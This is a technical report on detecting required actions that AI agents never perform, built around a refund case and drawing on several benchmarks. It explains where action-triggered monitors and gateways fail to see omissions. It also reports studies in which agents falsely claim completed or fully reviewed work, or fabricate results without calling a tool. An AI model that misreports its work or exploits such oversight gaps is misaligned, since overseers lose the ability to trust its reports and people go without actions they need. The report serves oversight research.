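# Detecting required actions that an AI agent never performed

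## Why a review triggered by actions misses actions that never happen

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is software, such as an order database or a payment system. A tool call is a structured request that contains the tool's name and the values it needs, such as the order and the amount for a 500 dollar refund. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

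Companies use AI agents to answer customers, change code and move money, and much of the oversight consists of reviewing the agents' tool calls. This review can catch an agent doing something it should not, which is the danger that comes to mind first. It does little to catch an agent that omits a required action, because the omission leaves no call to examine. Methods for finding missing actions draw on software verification, which checks records of events against stated rules, and on bookkeeping, which matches independent lists against each other.

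### Checks that run before each call

Action-triggered review examines something only when a recorded action sets it off. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one version. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against the operator's policies before allowing or denying access. AWS's tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, uses a refund tool as its example. Its single rule permits refunds below 1,000 dollars, so the gateway allows a request for 500 dollars and refuses one for 2,000. The gateway also logs its decisions.

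Operators write these rules in Cedar, a policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lists two effects, permit and forbid, which the policy engine applies when a request arrives. An operator can therefore write a rule that allows or blocks a refund, but not one that requires a refund.

Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a hook that runs the operator's own program before a tool call executes and can block the call (Anthropic, *Hooks reference*). Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that this is now the default setting. The design is common. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks of the same kind in Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, three other products for running or building agents, and *guardscope* (2026) describes a Microsoft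 toolkit that makes a policy decision on every tool call.

Usually, the agent proposes a tool call, the surrounding software holds it, and a checker reads the tool's name and input values to decide whether the call runs. Some checkers also keep a little history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes typical rules as inspecting the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. But this process starts only when the agent proposes a call.

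Policy writing also emphasizes actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitoring because "it is the agent's real-time actions that directly cause incidents". That is true of a mistaken transfer or a deleted file, but it leaves out incidents that happen because nobody acted.

### The returned laptop

A customer messages a shop's support agent to return an 800-dollar laptop and mentions that the battery has swollen. A swollen battery can catch fire, so the shop's policy requires a refund and, within 24 hours, a report to the product-safety team. The agent looks up the order and issues the refund, then the session ends, and nobody ever files the safety report. The trace contains only the lookup and the refund. A gateway that permits lookups and applies the refund limit from the AWS tutorial would correctly allow both, because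 the lookup is harmless and the refund is under the limit.

The safety report is an obligation, which is a requirement to perform a given action once a stated condition holds. The trigger is the event or fact that brings the obligation into force, here the customer's remark about the battery. Discharge means fulfilling the obligation, and is shown by evidence that the action took effect, such as a report number from the safety team's system. An omission is a required action that the agent had not performed by the time it was due. A commission is a wrong or forbidden action that the agent performed, such as refunding somebody else's order. In this case the gateway examines neither the trigger, which arrived in a chat message, nor the discharge, which never happened.

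One possible fix is to hold the refund until the report is filed. Barke and Murali (2026) give a similar example in *Agents as Software*, an essay on applying programming-language research to agents. Their monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether a stated rule holds, blocks a refund until the agent has verified that the returned item arrived. This gives a gateway a call to block when a required action is missing, but it works only if such a call comes later. If the agent never issued the refund either, the missing report would go unnoticed. Even if the agent did everything properly, the customer would have to wait for her money over paperwork that has nothing to do with her claim. The check would also need to know about the battery, but a Cedar policy, as AWS explains, considers only who makes the request, which tool and gateway it names, and the values and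 tags that come with it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, describe a similar real run. A coding agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was asked to add a "Remember me" login to Rdiffweb, an open-source program for managing backups. The agent changed the authentication code and stopped after the functional tests passed, but it never wrote the server-side check that rejects expired sessions. An old session cookie therefore kept working after it should have expired. A guard model, a second model that screens the agent's behaviour, would find no forbidden action in that run, and Feng and colleagues judge such omissions more common than forbidden actions in the runs they studied. The missing check was a few lines of code rather than a separately named call, so even a full list of the calls the task required might not have exposed it.

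### Five situations behind the same gap

Even if someone notices that the laptop's log of completed actions contains no safety report, that alone does not establish an omission, because at least five different sequences of events would leave the same gap.

| Situation | In the laptop case | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | The agent issued the refund and stopped | Grounds for thinking the report was due, a complete list of the agent's calls, and no report in the safety team's system |
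| Attempted but failed | The agent submitted the report and the form returned an error | The result of the call, kept together with the call |
| Done but not recorded | The safety system accepted the report, but its reply got lost | A search of the safety system by order number |
| Done by someone else | A shop employee read the chat and filed the report | The name on the report, and a rule about whose report counts |
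| Rightly not done | The swollen battery was in another device, which the shop never sold | The policy with its exceptions, and the facts of the case |

The agent's closing message is poor evidence for any of these. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, includes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool call and invented its entire response. The message can also mislead when the agent tried to act and failed. In the experiments of *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate refused certain bookings but notified the agent only on the following turn, so some replies to the user read as if the work were complete. The fix was to return the refusal within the same turn, before the agent replied.

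A gateway's log can mislead too, because the gateway decides before the tool runs. An "allowed" entry for a safety report shows only that the agent was permitted to file it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study of simulated airline and retail service, Im (2026) therefore counts a database change only when the call is followed by a result that is not an error, and records the rest as failed writes. Even that test can miss what *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a "silent failure", in which a failed action appears to succeed and neither the agent nor any later check raises an alarm. A reviewer can confirm that the action took effect with a receipt, which is evidence from the system the agent acted on rather than from the agent's own words.

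Receipts also help with the opposite error, in which an agent performed an action but the record of it is missing. The traces in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) include the points at which the system behind a tool committed a change, the responses that were lost on the way back, and the system's final state. An investigator can use such a trace to establish that a report was filed even though the agent never received a response. An ordinary list of calls and replies would not show this, and neither would a gateway's log if the agent filed the report by a route that bypassed the gateway. If a completed action is mistaken for an omission, the agent may repeat it. A second safety report wastes a few minutes, but an agent that repeats a refund because the first confirmation was lost pays the customer twice.

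When agents pass work to each other, it is also hard to decide where one party's record ends and another's begins. Barke and Murali consider an agent that acquires a resource and then delegates work on it to a sub-agent, under the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. The same run satisfies or breaks the rule depending on whether the log places the parent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. For the laptop, the shop would have to decide whether the support agent meets its obligation only by filing the report or also by handing the case to a colleague.

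Identifying correct inaction requires knowing what the task required, because no further evidence about what happened will distinguish it from a missed action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts an agent's decisions by what the task required and what the agent did. The agent calls no tool in both the "missed tool call" and "correct no-tool" categories, which differ only in whether the task required one. Im similarly classifies each run by whether a write, meaning a change to the database, was expected and whether one took effect. When no write takes effect, the run is a "missed action" if a write was expected and a "correct refusal" otherwise. Notes that accompany each benchmark task specify whether to expect a write. Im points out that the result can't be computed without such notes, and suggests that a working service could specify whether a write should occur for each type of request.

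The laptop case shows how detailed that specification has to be. The refund was an expected write, so the run would count as a "correct action" in Im's grid. That label suits what Im set out to measure, which is only whether some expected write occurred, but a single yes-or-no value per run can't show that a second required write is missing. Sorting runs by type of request would not help much either. The customer asked for a return, and most returns need no safety report, but this one did because of a single sentence in the chat.

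### Two words that change meaning between papers

"Omission" and "obligation" have other senses in the literature, which can lead a reader to mistake a finding for its opposite. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) uses "omission constraint" for a prohibition, such as never using bullet points, and "commission constraint" for a requirement, such as including an incident number in every response. An agent that breaks one of Gamage's omission constraints has done something forbidden, which is a commission in the sense defined above. In the models that showed the effect, compliance with prohibitions declined as the conversation grew, while most of the requirements held up better. The title therefore does not mean that agents increasingly forget required actions. The requirements also concerned the wording of replies, so the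 result is weak evidence about required tool calls either way.

"Obligation" often means a precondition. The five obligations that Kekatos and colleagues test all require a matching approval, consent or confirmation earlier in the trace than a risky action. For example, the agent must not delete anything without prior approval. Barke and Murali likewise speak of a pending obligation when a refund has to wait for a check on the returned goods. An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of this sort, but it would break the laptop policy, which requires an action whatever else the agent does. Feng and colleagues use "obligations" differently, to mean required safety-critical actions that the agent did not perform. These are omissions under the definitions given earlier.

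### What any detector needs

Detecting an omission requires a statement of what the agent had to do, evidence of what it did, and a time to compare the two. The gateway in the laptop case had only part of the evidence, the calls that passed through it, and it could check only when a call arrived.

Current software can already run checks at moments that don't depend on a call. Claude Code has hooks for when the model finishes responding and for when a session terminates, according to Anthropic. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules about agents, lets a rule fire before an action, on a change of state, or when the agent finishes its task, and the rule's conditions can draw on the user's request and the run so far. An operator could write a rule that requires the software to file a safety report or ask a person to look if the customer has mentioned a swollen battery and the trace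 contains no report when the agent finishes. But somebody has to write that rule first. A program that runs at the end of the session with only a list of permitted actions can't tell that a required one is missing. The end of the session is also too early to call the missing report an omission under this policy, which allows 24 hours to file it, and the agent may no longer be running when that deadline passes.

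## How often agents leave out required actions

There is no general omission rate for AI agents. Researchers can count omissions only where someone has decided what the task required, so most of the figures come from tests built for the purpose. The figures also measure different things. Missing calls made up 58% of failed checks in one benchmark, while 57% of one model's runs in another lacked a required safety step.

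### Calls missing from procedural tasks

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 285 tasks in six domains, including retail, airline booking, cabin safety and office purchasing. Each task had a procedural manual, from which software generated a set of checks on the agent's trace. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 8,550 attempts.

The agents failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these failures, a required call never appeared with the right input values. In another 18%, an anchor call was missing. An anchor is the call that an ordering rule uses as its reference point, such as the stock check that must come before a purchase order. Together, these two kinds account for 76% of failed checks, while forbidden calls account for 20% and correct calls in the wrong order for only 2%. Missing required calls made up 49% to 67% of the failures in every domain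 and 51% to 71% for every model, so the result isn't due to a single model or manual.

These percentages count failed checks rather than runs, so a run that skips three lookups counts three times. A single omission can also cause more than one kind of failure. In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item on an order that can no longer be changed. Two of the smaller models, Qwen3 8.2B and Gemma4 8.0B, looked up the order and immediately made the call to change it in all five attempts. Those runs failed both the checks for the skipped item lookups and the check that forbids the change, so some forbidden calls resulted from omissions. The "missing" category also includes cases where an agent made the right call with a wrong value.

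The skipped calls were mostly lookups, such as item details in retail (615 failures) and inventory checks in purchasing (449). A gateway could catch many of these by holding the purchase or order change that follows. No later call depends on the laptop's safety report. The closest match to that report is probably a tool for processing hazard reports, which had 227 missing-call failures in the cabin-safety domain.

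In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave agents simulated calendar, weather and medical tools and checked whether each run executed every call that the request needed, in the right order where order mattered. The share of runs that failed ranged from 17% for o3-mini to 94% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, across seven models that are now old. A run also failed if the tool rejected a required call as malformed, which happened often because the agents' instructions did not list the tools' input fields.

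### Runs with no tool call at all

Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 94% of those runs, and in 51% of them it reported values or completed actions that no tool result supported. The software around the model caused much of this. The model tended to write a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before executing the request. In a companion experiment, 462 of the 469 runs with no executed tool call followed this pattern. In terms of the laptop case, these calls are closer to "attempted but failed" than to "never attempted". Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its native tool-calling interface, so these rates depend on the software as well as the model.

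Gurram also tested a runtime monitor, which withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number not found in any tool result. On Gemini-2.0-Flash, the monitor rarely fired, and the agent answered 97.2% of 600 tasks. An agent that makes few calls produces few tool errors. The monitor also cannot catch an invented result when no tool ran, because it has no tool result to compare with the answer. A rule that every weather answer needs a completed weather lookup would flag such a run, but the monitor had no list of required calls.

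The monitor often withheld answers on GPT-4o-mini (186 of 475 checkable tasks), but with little benefit. Without the monitor, the same agent had answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly. Withholding 186 answers at random would be expected to catch about 130 wrong ones. In the revised text, Gurram withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools.

Anand and colleagues also found empty traces, in which the model replied in text but called no tools. These made up 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures in the cabin-safety domain, a far higher share than for any other combination of model and domain. The researchers suspect that the very long manual triggered some kind of passivity or refusal. Other traces were missing rather than empty, because GPT-OSS 20.9B crashed without leaving a readable one in 7.6% of its attempts, and in 23.4% of those in the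 purchasing domain. A detector that treats a crash as an empty trace would report omissions with no record of what the agent did.

### Safety steps missing from working code

The Rdiffweb login example, in which the agent never wrote the check for expired sessions, comes from a larger comparison by Feng and colleagues. They ran agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of real software tasks that tests function and security separately. For each run that failed the security tests, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the trace and labelled the cause as a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation, or both.

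| Share of runs that passed the functional tests | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the security tests | 80.77% | 75.82% |
| Had an unfulfilled obligation | 56.92% | 45.60% |
| Had a forbidden action | 30.00% | 33.52% |

The last two rows add up to more than the first, so at least 6% of GLM-5.3's runs and 3% of DeepSeek's had both labels. Unfulfilled obligations were nearly twice as common as forbidden actions for GLM-5.3, but the difference was smaller for DeepSeek.

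The comparison leaves out every run that failed the functional tests, because SusVibes cannot score the security of those runs. The labels also depend on a model's judgement, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Code that accepts an expired session could count as a missing check or as a forbidden grant of access, and relabelling such cases would change the ratio. The 57% also shouldn't be read as a rate for coding work in general, because SusVibes concentrates on code where security is at stake. Most of the 5,684 runs that Feng and colleagues collected on other software benchmarks contained nothing relevant to safety.

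### Omissions in a live service

Benchmarks test agents on tasks prepared in advance. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. A failure counted as silent if the automated indicators showed nothing wrong while it was happening.

Wu's largest class, with eight incidents, is "operational omission and forensic blind spots". It includes both steps that nobody performed and diagnostic tools that failed to detect a problem. The failure that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, was of the second kind. The operating system was blocking both a backup and the tools that Wu used to investigate, whose empty output looked normal. The clearest omission was a daily analysis job that the developers had written, tested and registered, but that never ran because someone forgot to add a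 line to the system's scheduler by hand. The agent hadn't skipped anything, but the result was the same as in the laptop case because a job that never starts writes no log.

People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of these failures. Wu later reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought of.

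The eight incidents can't be used to calculate an omission rate. Wu included only failures that someone had found and fully investigated, and doesn't report how many required steps were completed properly. Wu and an AI collaborator also classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

### Unfinished work reported as done

Wu's users noticed missing output because they expected it every day. For a one-off task, a user may have only the agent's closing message to go by. In a small test of browser agents, a developer ran two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on four web tasks and independently checked the final state of the page. Of the 160 runs, 91 ended in a false report of success, and none ended with the agent reporting failure. Five others ran out of steps without reaching a conclusion. In a separate condition, the developer cut off a login session halfway through,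 and Mistral Small did report the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The page check doesn't show whether an agent skipped an action or took a wrong one, since a missing click and a mistaken click can both leave the page in the wrong state.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured omissions and false reports in the same runs. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit. Each model could take in all the files at once, and a file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. Claude Fable 5 did best, reading at least part of every file in 47 of its 100 runs.

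Among the incomplete runs, 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. (Smyth and colleagues call the undisclosed gap an "omission"; this report uses the word for the unread file.) Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while runs that opened every file missed 32.4%. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate work to sub-agents, coverage improved, but most of the reports that remained incomplete were still misleading.

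These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in everyday coding sessions, even though it counted all false or unsupported claims, not only those about omitted work. Of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim. The paper's breakdown by type uses a separate set of 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. About 32% of these claims described work as complete or correct when a required part was missing or a problem remained.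 Fewer than 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken, or when.

In one case the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the proposed change that the user wanted updated stayed the same. The trace contains a successful upload, so a check that looked only for an upload call would have passed.

An agent's circumstances can change what it reports even when its progress stays the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested this by removing the agent's ability to continue an unfinished task. False reports of completion rose in all nine model deployments, by 9.2 to 87.6 percentage points. The change also moved responsibility for the remaining work away from the agent, so some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do.

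### Figures for newer models

Developers now track false reports of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models, the safety documents published with each release, include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. The results depend heavily on the test. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic's card as reporting a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of code work for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs and in 74% of its incomplete ones. Summarising a coding session and reading a large set of files are different tasks, and the rate for one can't be used to predict the rate for the other.

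Progress between versions is also uneven. OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That count covers misaligned behaviour in general, so the rate of false completion may have fallen by a different amount. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that it more often asserts things it knows to be false when instructed to.

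Gurram's rates are the least likely to hold for current agents, since they come from old models and from software that discarded tool requests. The *MANTRA* shares may also shift, because the models tested were small or inexpensive and varied widely in how often they changed data before looking anything up, the habit behind many failures. In the airline domain, GPT-OSS 20.9B did this in 31% of attempts, while Qwen3.6 36B never did. Anand and colleagues think smaller models could learn to look things up first through prompting or further training. The SusVibes and file-review figures come from more recent models, but neither set of tests included GPT-6 Astra. Wu's forgotten scheduler entry depends least on the model, because a person was responsible for the missing step.

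## Writing down what the agent must do

A program that looks for omissions needs a list of obligations it can compare with a trace. The obligations may come from a policy, a manual or the user's request. People write these for other people, who fill in the gaps. For example, an instruction to report dangerous products promptly doesn't specify who must report them, to whom, how soon, or what counts as a report.

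### The obligation record

An obligation record stores the answers to these questions in separate fields. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that share a memory. They store each obligation's subject and scope, who is responsible, who may settle it, when it takes effect, its deadline, the permitted ways to discharge it, and its exceptions. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also link each obligation to the passage it came from. A similar record for the laptop's safety report might read as follows.

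| Field | Entry for the safety report |
|---|---|
| Source | The clause on dangerous products in the returns policy, with its version |
| Trigger | The customer says that a product she bought from the shop has a swollen battery |
| Required effect | The safety team's system contains a report of the fault |
| Object | The laptop on this order, identified by order number |
| Responsible party | The support agent, until a named employee accepts the case |
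| Deadline | 24 hours after the customer's message |
| Exceptions | The shop did not sell the product, or the safety team already has a report on this laptop |
| Accepted evidence | A report number from the safety team's system that matches the order |

The required effect is an entry in the safety team's system, not a call to a particular tool. The agent can therefore file the report by any route, and a call that returned an error doesn't count. Filling in the fields also shows what the policy left undecided. Someone has to choose whether its 24 hours start at the customer's message, the refund or the end of the chat.

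*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating training tasks for agents, separates whether an obligation applies from whether its effect holds. It defines an obligation by the public evidence that establishes it, the set of objects to consider, an applicability condition α and an outcome condition φ. The agent complies if α implies φ for every object in the set. The implication is true whenever α is false, so an agent handling a return with no battery fault complies without filing a report. But a program that doesn't recognise "the case has puffed up" as a description of a swollen battery will also set α to false, and will wrongly count the agent as compliant when it files no report.

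The set of objects matters because an agent can perform a duty for some of them and skip the rest. In one of Hao and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.6-27B had to schedule training for six employees. Its schedule and publication record agreed with each other, but both left out two of the six. A check that a schedule existed, or that the two documents matched, would have passed.

### From a sentence to a rule that a program can run

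*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) uses a language model to translate the written policy of an in-car assistant into rules. One sentence requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The model first turns this sentence into a rule triggered by the air-conditioning tool. A second pass adds the 20% threshold, the tool that reads the window positions and the call that closes a window. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule produces two obligations, to close the driver's window and to close the passenger's.

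Such a rule becomes active only when the agent uses or proposes one of its trigger tools. In the laptop case, the trigger is a sentence in a chat, which no tool reads. Bouchekir and colleagues' system also lists each explicit request the user makes, but the customer asked for a return, not a safety report.

Some sentences can't become enforceable rules. If Bouchekir and colleagues' program cannot validate the inputs of the required call, the rule becomes advice. Li and colleagues let an obligation block an agent only if it is mandatory, its details come from the source text, an authorised source can supply evidence, and the checking program has passed its tests. The system treats other requirements as advice or does not judge them. These conditions prevent many false alarms, but they make enforcement depend on how easy a duty is to check rather than how much it matters. For example, the battery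 report would become advice if the shop's software could not search the safety team's system.

### The states of an obligation

An obligation's state depends on both the trace and the time. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) defines obligation states for GUCON, a framework for rules about data use. A GUCON obligation has a condition and an action that a named party must perform. It also has a start time, a deadline or both. The table adds two states that GUCON doesn't define, "not yet in force" and "waived", and uses "pending" for what GUCON calls "not satisfied".

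| State | Meaning | The safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet in force | The condition is false or the start time has not arrived | The customer has not mentioned the battery |
| Pending | The obligation is in force, the deadline has not passed and the record shows no performance | Three hours after her message, there is no report |
| Fulfilled | The party acted between the start time and the deadline | The agent filed the report after five hours |
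| Violated | The deadline has passed and the record shows no performance | After 25 hours, there is no report |
| Expired | The deadline has passed | 25 hours have gone by, with or without a report |
| Waived | Somebody with authority has lifted the obligation | The safety team has said that it needs no report |

In GUCON, an obligation can have more than one state at once. In Akaichi and colleagues' hospital example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. The patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30. When the program evaluates the case after the deadline, it labels the obligation both fulfilled and expired. An alert on every expired obligation would therefore raise a false alarm in this case, even though the doctor signed ten hours before the deadline.

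Late performance is harder to classify, and GUCON's definitions and algorithm treat it differently. Under the definitions, an obligation is violated only while the record contains no performance at all. Filing a safety report after 30 hours would therefore end the violation without fulfilling the obligation, which would count only as expired. The algorithm labels late performance a violation. That works better in the laptop example, because the shop needs to know that the report was six hours late. The agent should still file the late report, because the delay hasn't made the battery any safer.

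An obligation with no deadline can never be violated under either version, because GUCON represents a missing deadline as infinity and no time is later than that. In Akaichi and colleagues' example, a doctor must share a treatment plan with a patient once the patient's laboratory results are ready. If the doctor never does, the obligation stays pending forever. GUCON treats a set of records as compliant when no obligation in it is both expired and violated, so a hospital where no doctor ever shared a plan would count as compliant.

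Manuals do contain duties without a deadline. The purchasing manual in *MANTRA*, the benchmark by Anand and colleagues, requires the agent to "eventually" look for a refurbished unit when new equipment would take more than a week to arrive. A gateway could hold the standard order until the agent has looked, but it could not enforce the treatment plan this way because no later call depends on it. Whoever writes the record has to add a deadline, or at least a date on which a person reviews whatever is still pending.

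### Discharge, deferral and waiver

Yu and colleagues define five ways to settle an obligation. Their cases mostly concern information that agents pass to each other, such as news that a manager has withdrawn approval for an order.

- **Preserve:** the agent carries the information forward without overstating the evidence for it.
- **Update:** newer or stronger evidence replaces the old information, and the record still shows where it came from.
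- **Resolve:** the agent retires conflicting versions so that one remains in effect.
- **Qualify:** the agent narrows a claim to what the evidence supports.
- **Authorised deferral:** the policy permits a delay, and the record names an owner, a condition and a strictly later deadline.

In every case, the party that acts must have the authority to do so. The action must have the same subject and scope as the obligation, be causally linked to it, and take effect after the trigger and by the deadline. Its effect must also last until evaluation.

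The deferral rule helps decide whether the support agent may hand the laptop case to a colleague. A message that the agent has "passed this on" does not count, because it names no owner or deadline. If the policy allowed the extra time, a handover would count if it named an employee who will file the report once the customer sends a photograph, and by noon on Wednesday at the latest. The obligation would then stay on the list under its new owner.

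The five do not include a waiver, although a policy can contain exceptions. It makes sense to require similar details for a waiver, including who lifted the obligation and under which clause. Otherwise, an agent could clear its list by declaring its duties unnecessary. Yu and colleagues mark an obligation as uncertain rather than absent when the policy is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

Because the effect must last, the evidence must also show that nothing undid it. In one pair of runs, both agents restored a secure connection setting and received the same confirmation, but in one run a later rollback undid the repair. Yu and colleagues tested 398 pairs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. When they removed one type of evidence from each pair, such as who had received a message or whether a repair had lasted, the two records became identical in 328 pairs, so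 no reviewer could have told them apart. For the laptop, a report number proves that the agent submitted a report, but the shop would also have to check that nobody had withdrawn it before the deadline.

### Comparing two translations of the same manual

A language model can make mistakes when it translates a manual into obligations. Anand and colleagues look for these mistakes by having a model translate each passage into two different forms and checking where the two disagree. Their method produced the 285 tasks in which missing calls were the main type of failure.

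1. Software divides the manual into passages and a model identifies which ones refer to each other. The software then samples two to four passages, favouring those it has used least.
2. The model, GPT-5.4, writes a scenario from the sample, with a request for the agent and the facts of the case. In one scenario an employee requests a monitor that is in stock.
3. The model writes checks for that scenario. The agent must check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, and it must not create a purchase order.
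4. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages. For each tool, this specifies what must be true before a call and what becomes true afterwards.
5. Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.

The wording of a check determines whether it can detect an omission. In Anand and colleagues' notation, if a check requires the report to come "after" the refund, it passes even when the agent never files a report. Using "follows" instead catches the missing report, because the check then fails unless the trace contains the refund call and then the report call.

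The solver searches in two directions. The forward search looks for a trace that passes every check but breaks a precondition in the world model, which suggests that a check is missing. For the monitor, an early set of checks required the inventory check and the warehouse assignment but did not specify their order. Z3 found a trace that assigned the worker before checking inventory, so the software added a rule that the inventory check must come first.

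For each check *c*, the backward search looks for a trace that the world model permits and that fails *c* but passes every other check. Such a trace suggests that *c* may be too strict, and a language model decides whether to delete the check.

The search and repair cycle runs for up to five rounds, and the researchers discarded the cases that still needed human review after the fifth. Of 703 generated test cases, 297 passed both searches, and the researchers removed another 12 by hand.

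Agreement is good evidence about order and preconditions, because it means that the solver can find no trace within 16 calls that passes the checks but breaks a precondition of a tool they mention. It is much weaker evidence that the list of duties is complete. The world model restricts only what must be true when a tool runs and never requires a tool to run, so a trace with no calls breaks none of its rules.

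Suppose the shop used this method on its returns policy and the checks left out the safety report. The forward search would not catch the omission, because an agent that never files a report violates no precondition. If the checks included the report, the backward search would flag that check as possibly too strict, because the world model permits a trace that does everything else and omits the report. The language model would then decide whether to keep the check. So the solver provides no evidence that a duty belongs on the list when no other call depends on it, and can even prompt its removal.

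Both translations also start from the same sampled passages. In one of Anand and colleagues' medical scenarios, the sample said to treat diabetes with insulin or a food high in glucose, such as cookies. The resulting check accepted only cookies. A passage outside the sample listed corn, yogurt, cake and other suitable foods. The cross-check passed, and the researchers found the error by reading the test cases. A duty can be missed in the same way if the sample includes the returns section but not the section on dangerous products.

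Finally, the same model wrote both translations, so it could misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every automatically validated case and found none in which the model had invented the same thing in both. But a duty missing from both translations is harder to catch, because an inspector can see an invented rule in the text and question it, but has to go back to the manual to notice an omission.

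### Writing, extracting or mining the list

People can write the obligations themselves, extract them from documents with a language model, or infer them from past runs. Anand and colleagues think writing them by hand can give high quality but takes a lot of work to extend to new domains and long manuals. Writing a few general rules can save effort. Kekatos and colleagues use five templates to cover deletion, payments, external sharing and two other classes of risky action. For precise results, however, the rule writer still has to tie each approval to a particular object and time window, which brings back much of the work. When a handwritten list is wrong, it is usually too short or too general.

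Language models can extract rules cheaply. *DOCKET* (2026) used a small model to extract obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions from about 40,000 US rule documents for $67.60, or less than a fifth of a cent per document. Accuracy is harder to establish. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports 75% to 85% accuracy for earlier rule-extraction systems on isolated extraction tasks, and *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its extracted rules align closely with human ones.

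Reported scores can overstate how well these systems extract required actions from real documents. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that one earlier system scored 99% on policy text written by a language model, which lacked the compound sentences and ambiguous phrases of real documents. Several earlier extractors recorded who may access what but left out obligations.

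Extracted lists also tend to lose the details that omission checks need. *Executable Governance for AI* warns that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or wrong rules, and that a compact rule language may not capture time limits. If a duty loses its deadline, it stays pending forever and the agent can never violate it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) instructs the extracting model to take only directly stated rules. This reduces invented duties but leaves out implied ones, which are common in conversation.

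Mining infers rules from records of past behaviour. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) describes tools that infer temporal rules from finite traces, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact models of agents' behaviour in milliseconds. Mining takes little computation, but someone must first collect suitable traces. It can also reveal steps that experienced staff always perform but nobody has written down.

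Mined rules describe what agents did, which may differ from what they had to do. The mined model can include a habit, such as looking up the customer's address on every return, as if it were a duty. It can also omit a rare duty, especially if earlier agents skipped it too. If most past returns ended after the refund, the model will treat the laptop run as normal. *Automata from Agent Traces* uses only positive examples, so its model will lack any duty that those examples omit. Mined rules are therefore best used as suggestions for someone to compare with the policy.

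### Duties missing from the list

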